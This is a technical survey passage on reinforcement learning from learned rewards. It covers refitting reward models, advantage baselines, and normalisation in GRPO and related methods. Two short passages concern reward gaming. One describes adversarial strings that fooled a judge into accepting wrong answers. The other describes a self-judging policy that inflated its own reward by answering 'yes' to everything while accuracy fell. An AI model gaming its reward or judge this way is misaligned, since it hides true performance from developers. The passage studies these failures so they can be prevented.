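If a reward model loses accuracy because the policy's responses no longer resemble the data the reward model was trained on, the obvious remedy is to collect new data. A developer pauses training, samples pairs of responses from the current policy, has people compare them, refits the reward model and resumes. Ackermann and colleagues call this the direct solution but did not run it because they considered it too costly and slow. Their results therefore can't show how much of its benefit a cheaper method recovers.

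Their alternative reuses the old comparisons. It relies on the covariate-shift argument set out earlier, by which a reward model that can't represent the true reward needs a different best fit for each policy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a reward model to the labelled comparisons and train the policy against it, in most experiments with PPO, for 100,000 samples.
2. Give each old comparison the importance weight described earlier, which is large if the current policy is more likely than the original one to write its two responses.
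3. Refit the reward model with these weights.
4. Continue training with the new reward model, and measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one.

The table shows the trained policy's win rate against reference responses, according to an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The middle column shows a rival method, which also samples new responses from the current policy but labels them automatically instead of asking people.

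| Task and model | Ordinary training | Fresh responses, automatic labels | Reweighted old labels, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | – | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | – | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

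Reweighting beat ordinary training in all six settings, although only the first row is averaged over several seeds. The baseline in the third row looks weak, since DPO reached 64.8% with the same model. The automatic labels lowered the win rate in three of the four settings where Ackermann and colleagues tried them. New responses seem to help little without new information about which are better.

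The weights probably did not cause the improvement, however. Raw importance weights vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely under the current policy then keeps about 90% of its weight, so the reward model is refitted on almost the same data as before. The ablations, with one seed each, also suggest that the weights mattered little. Ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons in this series. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised that to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the two-stage gain thus came from letting the policy move further in steps, and the remaining 1.1 points are smaller than the variation between seeds. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary training also helped, but less.

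### Reward models that read the policy's internal state

Refitting a whole reward model at every step would take too much compute, so Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update only a small part of it. They also give it the policy's hidden states, which are lists of numbers the policy computes for each token as it processes a prompt and response. They had found that hidden states in deep layers are more similar for two responses with the same preference label than for two with different labels, so these states may contain information about quality that the reward model can use.

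The reward model processes the prompt and response as usual. Just before it computes the score, a small added module extracts information from the policy's last-layer hidden states and mixes it into the reward model's own summary of the text. The mix starts as the original summary alone and gradually shifts towards the new information. After each policy update, the training program forms a preference pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in every group, and trains only the added module and the scoring layer on these pairs. An extra term in the loss spreads out the scores within a group, because they tend to bunch together late in training.

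Adding the method to RLOO raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, and by 6.3 points on summaries. The AlpacaEval gain was 2.9 to 6.1 points after correcting for response length.

The preference pairs contain no outside information, because the reward model's own scores determine which response counts as better. If a response scored highest because of a bias, the update increases the gap between its score and the others. The method can adapt the scores to the policy's new style of writing, but it can't detect a wrong ranking. The improvement in win rates suggests that the rankings were mostly right in these runs, but the runs were fairly short, with 51,200 responses in total in the chat experiments.

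One repair that does use outside information is to search for a judge's weaknesses and retrain the judge on them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that did this with short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers. Retraining cut the average number of false positives in a GRPO run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. A new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time.

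### When the target moves

Each of these remedies changes the reward function during training, which makes the training reward curve much less informative. A jump after refitting may come only from a shift in the scores' arbitrary zero point, with no change in the policy.

When the reward changes, the value function, which predicts the expected reward, and the optimiser's running averages also go out of date. Ackermann and colleagues therefore reset both whenever they switched reward models. Refitting the reward model more often keeps it closer to the current policy, but they got worse results when they refitted after 25,000 or 50,000 samples instead of 100,000, probably because a new value function is an inaccurate baseline for a while. Huang, Xia and colleagues could change the reward at every step because they used RLOO and GRPO, which have no value function to retrain.

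The extreme case is a policy that grades itself. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no criteria and used the share that a judge marked as met as the reward. With a separate judge, this raised accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, by up to 11.1 points. When the policy was also the judge, without safeguards, it drifted towards answering "yes" to everything. By step 400, the measured reward had improved but accuracy had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%.

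The gradient shows where the extra freedom comes from. If the same parameters $\theta$ determine both the responses and the expected score $r_\theta$, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

The first term makes high-scoring responses more likely, as in ordinary training. The second term raises the judge's scores for the responses it is already given, and is zero when the judge is fixed. Even if a program computes only the first term, the update changes the judge, because the judge and the policy share parameters.

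Dash and colleagues stabilised training by training the judge on labelled examples alongside the policy update, and by penalising "yes" verdicts on checklists that a response had failed. The labelled examples anchor the judge to something the policy can't change. Gupta and Joshi report similarly that, with rewards based on majority votes, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose the same number at random.

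## What baselines and normalisation assume about the reward

Refitting a reward model can shift the zero point of its scores, and subtracting the mean score within each group removes the shift. Even with a fixed reward model, the zero point can differ between prompts in the same batch, because training on pairs leaves it arbitrary for each prompt.

### Offsets between prompts

The labels don't determine a prompt's average score, which depends on the network's initialisation and how it generalises. *Poolwise* shows that adding a suitable constant to each prompt's scores can make differences between prompts account for any share of the total variance from none to almost all, without changing the Bradley-Terry loss or any ranking within a prompt.

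Other kinds of training data would determine the offsets. When a reward model is fitted to absolute ratings, its loss increases if all its scores for a prompt are too high. *Poolwise* finds that a regression loss pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would also link the scores across prompts, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not rule out such comparisons.

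Suppose a batch contains two prompts. The scores average 5 on one and 1 on the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each, so the batch mean is 3. With the batch mean $b$ as baseline, each advantage has two parts:

$$r_i - b = (r_i - \bar r_x) + (\bar r_x - b)$$

The first part compares responses to the same prompt. The second is about +2 for every response to one prompt and −2 for every response to the other. Its average effect is zero because it doesn't depend on the response, but in any single update it raises the probability of the responses the policy sampled for the high-scoring prompt, good or bad. Here it contributes 16 times as much to the squared advantages as the useful first part does.

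The offsets also increase the batch-wide standard deviation of the raw scores. In the example it is $\sqrt{0.5^2+2^2} \approx 2.06$, but it would be 0.5 if the training program subtracted each group's mean first. Dividing by 2.06 instead of 0.5 makes the real differences about a quarter as large.

Binary correctness rewards have no arbitrary offset, since 0 and 1 mean the same on every prompt, but prompts still differ in difficulty. If a policy solves one prompt 10% of the time and another 90% of the time, the batch mean is 0.5. A correct answer to the hard prompt then gets +0.5 instead of the +0.9 it would get with a per-prompt baseline, and a wrong one gets −0.5 instead of −0.1. A batch-wide baseline is therefore noisy for binary rewards too, but its error can never exceed 1, while learned scores have no such limit.

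### Dividing by the group's spread

Once the program has subtracted the group mean, it can leave the advantages as they are, divide them by the standard deviation of the whole batch, $s_B$, or divide them by that of the group, $s_g$. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* compares the last two:

$$A_i^{\text{group}} = \frac{s_B}{s_g}\,A_i^{\text{batch}}, \qquad \sum_i \big(A_i^{\text{group}}\big)^2 = G-1, \qquad \sum_i \big(A_i^{\text{batch}}\big)^2 = (G-1)\,\frac{s_g^2}{s_B^2}$$

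Group scaling gives every group with any spread the same total weight. Batch scaling weights each group by its variance.

Multiplying each group's rewards by a different positive number therefore leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. *ViRA* (2026) proves this and shows that batch scaling cancels only a factor common to the whole batch. This matters for Bradley-Terry scores because the labels constrain their scale but not their offset. Subtracting the mean removes only what the labels left undetermined, but dividing by the group's standard deviation also discards information about scale that the labels supplied.

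With binary rewards, little is lost. If $m$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, the sample variance is

$$s_g^2 = \frac{m(G-m)}{G(G-1)}$$

In a group of eight rollouts with mixed results, the standard deviation of the rewards ranges from 0.354, with one or seven correct answers, to 0.535, with four. The largest divisor is only 1.51 times the smallest, so dividing by the standard deviation is close to dividing by a constant. This ratio grows with group size, to 2.1 for 16 rollouts and 4.0 for 64.

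Learned scores have no such minimum. *TreeRPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two groups with rewards [0, 0, 1, 1] and [0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0.51]. Both have a mean of 0.5, but their population standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.01. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups the advantages [−1, −1, 1, 1]. Without the division, the advantages in the first group would be 50 times as large as those in the second. If the rewards were Bradley-Terry scores, the gap of 0.02 in the second group would correspond to a 50.5% probability that a labeller prefers the higher-scored response.

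The extreme case is a group in which one response leads seven equal ones by $\delta$. The mean is $\delta/8$ above the seven, the sample standard deviation is $\delta/\sqrt 8$, and the leader's advantage is

$$\frac{\tfrac{7}{8}\,\delta}{\delta/\sqrt{8}} = \frac{7}{\sqrt 8} \approx 2.47$$

The lead cancels. The table compares this with the other two choices, holding the batch's standard deviation at 0.5.

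| Lead over seven equal scores | No division | Batch scaling | Group scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 2.47 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 8.75 | 17.5 | 2.47 |

Programs usually add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* uses 0.0001, and with that value a reward lead of 0.01 still produces an advantage of 2.41.

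The bottom row shows a benefit of group scaling. No response in a group of eight can get an advantage above 2.47, so a gibberish response can't dominate the batch even if the reward model gives it an extremely high score. Without this scaling, that one error could outweigh every other response.

Even without a learned component, rewards within a group can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, which dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies. *ViRA* considers a correctness reward with a tiny penalty for extra steps, such as zooming into an image. If all 12 rollouts in a group are correct and one takes an extra step, that rollout gets an advantage of −3.32, however small the penalty. A wrong answer in a half-correct group gets only −1, so training penalises the extra step more than the mistake. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* finds the same effect in rewards that average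 over several human answers. If one of 40 people suggested a film, a list that includes it can get the same advantage as if all 40 had, though the paper calls this a worst case, not a typical outcome.

### When division amplifies noise

Tiny gaps do no harm if they are accurate. To see when they aren't, write each score as utility plus noise, as *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) does:

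$$r_i = u_i + e_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(r) = v_u + v_e$$

Here $v_u$ is the variance of utility among responses to one prompt, $v_e$ is the variance of the noise, and the two are independent. In a large group, division makes the average squared advantage equal to 1, and it splits into

$$\underbrace{\frac{v_u}{v_u+v_e}}_{\text{utility}} + \underbrace{\frac{v_e}{v_u+v_e}}_{\text{noise}} = 1$$

Within a single group, division multiplies utility and noise by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The damage comes from using different factors for different groups. For example, two prompts might both have noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, while the standard deviation of response quality is 1 on the first prompt and 0.1 on the second.

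| Contribution to the average squared advantage | Clear differences | Near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, no division | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Noise, no division | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Utility, group scaling | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Noise, group scaling | 0.08 | 0.90 |

Without division, utility accounts for 85% of the total over both prompts. With division, its share drops to 51%, because the near-tied prompt now counts as much as the other. Division therefore amplifies noise when differences in utility are smaller on some prompts but the noise stays about the same size. If the noise shrank in proportion, both prompts would have the same noise share, and division would not change utility's share of the total.

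Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a matching result for the gradient. With $G$ rollouts, the mean squared error of a normalised update is at least

$$\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{v_e}{v_u+v_e}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\rVert^2\big]$$

They describe this floor as inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. That is true only for a fixed amount of noise, and even then the floor can grow only so far, because the reward variance includes the noise. When the responses are equally good, all of the variance is noise, so the fraction is 1 and can't rise further.

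*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) includes a related proposition that a given small change to a group's scores moves the standardised advantages more when the group's spread is smaller. An error of 0.01 in one score can shift its advantage by about 0.01 in a group with a standard deviation of 1, and by about 0.1 in a group with a standard deviation of 0.1. The paper's remedy is to train the scores in each group to match the quantiles of a normal distribution, which keeps the spread from collapsing. But a group of equally good responses should have almost no spread, so stretching its scores would create false differences between the responses.

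Assuming independent errors makes reward models look better than they are, because a frozen model's errors don't average out over repeated visits to a prompt. If eight answers are equally good and the model scores longer ones slightly higher, the ranking reflects only length, and group scaling makes the push towards longer answers as strong as one based on a real difference in quality. The same bias would hardly matter in a group with large differences in quality, so scaling gives it the most influence on prompts where the policy has nothing else to learn.

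### Groups without variance and the weight of hard prompts

With binary rewards, a group of equally good responses has no spread at all, so all the advantages are zero. If the policy's success rate on a prompt is $m$, this happens with probability

$$m^G + (1-m)^G$$

For groups of eight, that probability is under 1% when the success rate is 50%, 43% when it is 10% and 92% when it is 1%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* applies the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with solve rates measured from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. It estimates that 44% of the prompts would give no signal in groups of eight, and 17% would give none in groups of 64. Llama had solved 11% of the problems in all 64 attempts or in none, so by this estimate larger groups wouldn't help on those.

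These silent groups waste computation but are otherwise harmless. DAPO discards them and samples more prompts until it has enough mixed groups. The same filter is useless for learned scores, because real-valued scores almost never tie. When a correctness checker would give every answer in a group the same reward, a reward model still ranks them, and group scaling gives that ranking full weight.

A filter for learned scores has to use a threshold instead. Yang, Guo and colleagues drop groups whose highest and lowest rewards differ by 0.1 or less. Wang, Gui and colleagues rank prompts by reward variance and keep the top ones that together account for a set share of the total, such as 90%. Both rules rely on a large spread reflecting real differences, but a prompt on which the reward model is unusually erratic would also pass.

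In mixed groups, the division also affects how much each prompt counts. Let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the average gradients of the log-probability over a group's correct and wrong responses, and $\sigma$ the population standard deviation of its rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that the update for the prompt is

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)\ \text{ with division}, \qquad \sigma^2\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)\ \text{ without}$$

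In both cases the update shifts probability from wrong responses to correct ones, and only its size differs. In a large group with success rate $m$, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, so dividing by $\sigma$ multiplies a prompt's weight by $1/\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. This factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. In effect, GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt m$ over prompts, while the version without division maximises the average success rate.

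On Big-Math, this nearly doubles the share of the gradient that goes to prompts solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, from 13.9% to 24.7%. The effect is weaker with small groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because many groups on these extreme prompts produced no gradient and the divisor for a group with both correct and incorrect answers cannot fall below a minimum value.

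Extra weight on hard prompts helps only if the rare accepted answers are correct. Suppose a policy solves a prompt 1% of the time and the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers. Two thirds of the accepted answers are then wrong, and each one that is the only accepted answer in its group gets an advantage of 2.47.

For learned scores, dividing by the group's standard deviation can change the direction of a prompt's update as well as its length. A response with an extreme score raises that standard deviation and so reduces its own advantage. On average, the policy therefore trains on a compressed version of the score, in which the difference between a good response and an outstanding one counts for less than it does in the raw score.

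### Bias in small groups

Silent groups also complicate the claim that the group mean is a good baseline. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, look only at mixed groups, the ones that produce an update. Take a prompt with a success rate of 10% and groups of eight. A mixed group has at least one success, so its mean is at least 0.125 and always overestimates the true rate. On average it is

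$$\frac{0.1}{1-0.9^8} \approx 0.176$$

Advantages in mixed groups are provably too low on average for prompts with a success rate below 50% and too high for prompts above it. With 16 rollouts, the average baseline in the example drops to 0.123.

It is easy to read too much into the title. As Yang, Chen and colleagues state, the group mean is unbiased when silent groups count too. The example shows how the errors cancel:

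| | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage with the true success rate as baseline | +0.900 | −0.100 |
| Average advantage in mixed groups | +0.788 | −0.168 |
| Average advantage over all groups | +0.788 | −0.088 |

Wrong responses get too large a penalty in mixed groups and none in all-wrong groups. The averages over all groups are exactly seven eighths of the correct values. This is the same harmless factor that separates the group mean from RLOO's leave-one-out baseline.

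Silent groups contribute nothing to the update, so dropping them also leaves the direction of a prompt's average update unchanged, but it can change the prompt's weight. A program that kept resampling this prompt until it got a mixed group would multiply the average update by $1/0.57$, or about 1.76. The bias therefore mostly concerns how much weight hard prompts should get, and the remedy that Yang, Chen and colleagues propose adjusts prompt weights, using the policy's recent accuracy as a reference.

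The result extends to continuous rewards between 0 and 1 when the program skips groups whose rewards have little spread and this changes the average group mean. A run on learned scores that uses every group skips none, so it doesn't have this bias.

### No division, or one scale for all prompts

The usual argument for group scaling, as El Mansouri and colleagues put it, is that it evens out the size of advantages across prompts, which lowers gradient variance and stabilises training. Leaving out the scaling assumes that a reward gap of a given size matters equally on every prompt. Bradley-Terry scores are designed to have this property, at least if the reward model is well calibrated.

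The spread of rewards within a group can also be useful information. In *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a trajectory planner, rewards varied more in groups with unsafe trajectories than in safe groups, so dividing by the group's standard deviation reduced the weight of the cases that mattered most for safety. *Plan-R1* divides by a fixed constant instead.

The constant is there because of the KL penalty. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a population standard deviation of at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the advantages. Removing the division without changing the penalty coefficient therefore makes the penalty at least twice as strong relative to the reward. A learned reward can have a standard deviation above 1, in which case removing the division weakens the penalty instead. Skywork-Qwen-8B's average gap of 10.7 points between better and worse responses suggests a standard deviation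 well above 1.

Yang, Guo and colleagues divide by $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward. The groups [0, 0, 1, 1] and [0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0.51] then get advantages of ±2 and ±0.04, which preserves the difference in their spread. For binary rewards, this divisor is the variance, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it gives even more weight than GRPO to prompts with mean rewards near 0 or 1. It also requires rewards between 0 and 1. For a group of Bradley-Terry scores with a mean of 1.3, the divisor would be −0.39, and the update would push the policy towards the worse responses.

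Batch-wide scaling keeps the relative weights of the undivided advantages and adapts to the reward model's overall scale, so the developer doesn't have to choose a constant. Like leaving advantages undivided, it assumes that reward gaps are comparable across prompts. With several hundred responses in a batch, an ordinary group barely affects the shared divisor $s_B$, but a single very large score can inflate it and shrink every other advantage. If the policy's responses become more alike during training, $s_B$ falls, which scales up the remaining differences, including the noise.

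### Quantile baselines

The mean is sensitive to outliers. If seven responses score 1 and one scores 9, the mean is 2, and the seven ordinary responses get a negative advantage. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang et al., 2025) instead uses a quantile of the group's rewards as the baseline. With the median, the seven responses get an advantage of zero. Like the mean, a quantile shifts with any constant offset in a prompt's scores, so subtracting it removes the offset.

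With binary rewards, the $K$-quantile baseline is 0 if the share of correct responses is at most $1-K$, and 1 otherwise. Suppose $K = 0.4$ and advantages are divided by the sample standard deviation. A group with three correct answers out of eight has a baseline of 0, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.93 and the wrong ones get 0. A group with six correct answers has a baseline of 1, so the two wrong responses each get −2.16 and the correct ones get 0. The policy therefore learns from rare successes on hard prompts and from the remaining failures on easy ones.

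This assumes that the checker puts each group on the right side of the threshold. In a group of eight with five correct answers, the three wrong ones should each get an advantage of −1.93. If the checker misses one correct answer, the share marked correct drops from 62.5% to 50%, the baseline switches to 0, and only the four accepted answers get a nonzero advantage, of +1.87 each. Under a mean baseline, the same error would change the other answers' advantages only slightly.

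### Baselines that remember earlier rollouts

A baseline can also come from earlier visits to the same prompt. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, sample only one response per prompt and keep two running counts for it, $\alpha$ for successes and $\beta$ for failures. After a reward $r$ of 0 or 1, they update

$$\alpha \leftarrow \rho\,\alpha + r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \rho\,\beta + (1-r), \qquad \hat v = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

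The baseline is the estimate $\hat v$ from before the update. It doesn't depend on the response being scored, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged. A wrong answer to a prompt with $\hat v = 0.1$ gets an advantage of −0.1 whatever other rollouts would have scored, so there are no silent groups. Xu and Ding then normalise the advantages over the whole batch.

The method assumes that old rewards still predict new ones, which becomes less true as the policy changes. It therefore multiplies the old counts by $\rho = 2^{-D/D_{\text{half}}}$, kept within set limits, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that last answered the prompt. For example, with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 5$, the estimate is 0.375. If the policy has since moved by $D_{\text{half}}$, $\rho$ halves both counts, and a new success raises the estimate to 0.5. Without the halving,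 it would rise only to 0.44.

For scores that aren't binary, Xu and Ding suggest an ordinary moving average with the same forgetting rule. This would learn each prompt's offset if the reward model stays fixed. But the rule only measures changes in the policy. If a developer refits the reward model while the policy is unchanged, $D$ is zero and the stored baselines keep their full weight even though they are now wrong, so the developer would have to reset them.

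A baseline estimated before training and then frozen avoids this bookkeeping but makes a stronger assumption, since it can't adjust as the policy changes. Xu and Ding raise this objection to the A*-PO method.

### Learned value functions

A value function is a trained network, so it can generalise across prompts and give a baseline for a prompt the policy has never seen. This works only if expected rewards follow patterns the network can learn. Prompt difficulty probably follows such patterns to some extent, but the per-prompt offsets in a Bradley-Terry model's rewards may not, and the value function still has to learn them. Xu and Ding add that value networks are often as large as the policy and notoriously unstable to train.

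Two reward functions that differ only by a prompt-dependent constant express the same preferences, but *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that PPO makes different updates for them when its value function starts from the same place. If one of them scores every response to a prompt 5 points higher, a value function that starts near zero gives all those responses an extra advantage of about 5 until it learns the offset. The paper proposes an update based on the difference between two responses' scores, which cancels the constant, as RLOO and GRPO do by subtracting a mean taken within the group.

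## Trials of baselines and normalisation under different rewards

If the noise argument is right, dividing by the group's standard deviation should do more harm with a reward model's scores than with binary correctness rewards. A clean test changes only the division and keeps the policy, prompts and reward the same. Several papers run this test for one kind of reward.

### Removing the division under both kinds of reward

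*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports the test for both kinds of reward. For chat, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 prompts from real user conversations. A Bradley-Terry reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored eight rollouts per prompt. For maths, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 problems, and the Hugging Face checker gave a reward of 0 or 1.

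| Reward | Measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Reward model | Arena-Hard win rate, creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Reward model | Meaningfully different answers per prompt | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Binary maths | Accuracy with one attempt, four contests | 23.4% | 23.5% |
| Binary maths | Solved at least once in 128 attempts | 53.4% | 53.4% |

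Removing the division improved every chat measure and left the maths average almost unchanged. Scores on individual maths benchmarks shifted slightly in both directions, rising 1.6 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and falling 0.9 points on the 675 of OlympiadBench.

The chat result comes from one trained model per setting. The 95% intervals for the two Arena-Hard scores overlap slightly, and they don't include the variation between training runs. But the researchers repeated the comparison with two other rewards, which multiplied the reward model's score by a measure of how much a response differed from the rest of its group. Without the division, the length-corrected win rate was 5.3 points higher with one of these rewards and 3.5 points higher with the other. Over all three comparisons, 14 of 15 measures improved without the division, so luck in a single run is an unlikely explanation.

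The two repeats have a complication of their own. Let $d_i$ be the diversity of response $i$, between 0 and 1, and add an arbitrary constant $c$ to all the Bradley-Terry scores for a prompt. The product becomes

$$(r_i + c)\,d_i = r_i d_i + c\,d_i$$

Subtracting the group mean doesn't remove the last term, because $d_i$ differs between responses. The arbitrary offset therefore affects how much reward the policy gets for diversity on that prompt, and if the scores are negative, diversity lowers the reward. The comparison in the table has no such term, so it is the cleanest of the three.

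The researchers attribute the contrast between chat and maths to noise and describe the binary rewards as noise-free, but the checker missed 5 to 12% of correct maths answers in Huang, Zeng and colleagues' audit. The maths result could equally well be explained by the standard deviations of small mixed groups of binary rewards, which differ too little for dividing by them to matter much, whether or not the rewards contain errors.

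The chat and maths experiments differ in more than the reward. The chat runs had a weak KL penalty and made one update per batch of rollouts, while the maths runs had no penalty and made four. Only one of the two policies had already learned to follow instructions. Each experiment is a controlled test of the division, but any difference between their results may not be due to the reward alone.

### Normalisation as a step size

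Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards can help when rewards are binary and correct. Their argument concerns curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the policy changes. A long step may overshoot where curvature is high, so a standard rule for gradient ascent sets the step size to $1/L$, where $L$ is an upper bound on the curvature.

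Let $m$ be the policy's success rate on a prompt and $V = m(1-m)$ the variance of its binary reward. Ge and colleagues analyse a simplified policy in which the log-probability of an answer is linear in the parameters, apart from a normalising constant, and each question has one correct answer. With $X$ as a bound on the size of the answers' features, they prove that

$$\lVert\nabla m\rVert \le 2XV, \qquad \lVert\nabla^2 m\rVert \le 4X^2V$$

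Both bounds shrink when the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, so a longer step is safe on those prompts. Dividing by $V$, as the second bound might suggest, doesn't account for the variance growing during the step. Within a distance of $\sqrt V/X$, the curvature is at most $\tfrac52X^2\sqrt V$, which gives a safe step size proportional to $1/\sqrt V$. GRPO's division by the standard deviation produces this scaling. With a learning rate of $2/(5X^2)$, the normalised step is at most $0.8\sqrt V/X$ long, so it stays within the distance where the curvature bound holds.

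From this they derive a convergence guarantee for GRPO that equals the guarantee without division multiplied by

$$C = \tfrac52 \times \text{average standard deviation over prompts and steps}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives a better guarantee if that standard deviation is below 0.4 on average, the value for a prompt solved 20% or 80% of the time. This compares two upper bounds, and a better bound doesn't ensure faster learning. The proof also assumes exact gradients and prompts that don't interfere with one another. Ge and colleagues measured the gradients for different prompts and found them nearly orthogonal at the start of training but more coupled later.

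The tests used maths problems with binary rewards, eight rollouts per prompt and three seeds per setting. All versions subtracted the group mean. The smaller model was trained at the learning rate that worked best without division, which should, if anything, favour the version without division.

| Policy and test | No division | Batch standard deviation | Group standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
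| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, easier GSM8K problems | 95.1% | 96.1% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder GSM8K problems | 84.2% | 85.3% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH level 2 | 54.1% | 55.7% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its own MATH training problems | 86.1% | 85.4% | 85.9% |

Group scaling did best in all three tests of the smaller model, beating no division by 2.1 to 4.2 points. The standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.4 to 1.5 points. For the larger model, all three versions ended within 0.7 points of one another, a difference about as large as the variation between seeds.

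Ge and colleagues attribute the difference to how much success rates vary among the prompts that still produce an update. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 68% of its training problems before training began, so few groups were mixed, and those had similar success rates. In the smaller model's runs, the three versions overlapped for the first 100 steps, separated between steps 100 and 300 as some problems became easy before others, and then stopped diverging. The factor $C$ was already below 1 during the first 100 steps, so it doesn't predict when the gap will appear.

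Runs on harder MATH problems weakly support this account. In these runs, the larger model scored about 6 points higher on AMC contest problems with group scaling than with no division, but each version used only one seed. All the evidence also comes from Qwen2.5-Math models, which can gain accuracy even from random rewards.

The variant that Ge and colleagues call IS-GRPO scored highest, at 87.1%, in the three-seed test at 7 billion parameters. It selects each prompt with a probability proportional to its estimated standard deviation, then divides by the group's standard deviation as usual. On average the two factors cancel, so the expected update points in the same direction as training without division. IS-GRPO scored about one point higher, probably because it spends fewer rollouts on prompts the policy always solves or always fails. This suggests that choosing prompts well can matter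 more than reweighting them afterwards.

The curvature argument extends to learned scores, but with a catch. In the same simplified policy, with $x$ for an answer's features, the curvature of the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r)(x-\bar x)(x-\bar x)^\top\big]$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the scores. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore still adapts the step size to the curvature of the *training* reward. If much of the variation in scores is error, the policy efficiently optimises the wrong target. The curvature and noise accounts are compatible because curvature affects how fast the policy can raise its training reward, while noise affects whether doing so improves the true reward.

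### Graded scores from rubrics and judges

Rubric rewards fall between binary verdicts and reward-model scores. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) take a weighted average of a rubric score, a judge's overall rating and, where possible, programmed checks of requirements such as word counts. Each part lies between 0 and 1, so the average does too.

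Instead of dividing by the group's standard deviation, they multiply each deviation from the mean by 6:

$$A_i = 6\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

This is the same as dividing every group by 0.167, so groups with close scores keep their small advantages.

In a diagnostic run with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the two rules performed alike at first. The version with the fixed factor later improved faster in both training reward and validation reward on IFEval, and reached a higher peak. Weng and colleagues show only smoothed curves from one run per version, with a different judge from the one in their main experiments. The effect is in the same direction as in the chat result above, but its size is uncertain.

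Another of their measurements shows why small differences in score can be unreliable. They took 100 prompts with checkable requirements and 16 stored responses to each, and scored every group ten times. When the scores used only the rubric and the judge's rating, a response's advantage changed sign between scorings 18.6% of the time. Adding the programmed checks lowered this to 11.8%. The responses were identical each time, so the changes came entirely from the graders. Subtracting the mean score can't correct these sign changes, and dividing by the spread of the scores gives them more weight in groups where the scores are close.

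The fixed factor also changes the overall size of the advantages, so the diagnostic run doesn't isolate the effect of changing the groups' relative weights. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient, but not a change in the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. However, that penalty was very weak in Weng and colleagues' main runs.

### Forecasts scored against outcomes

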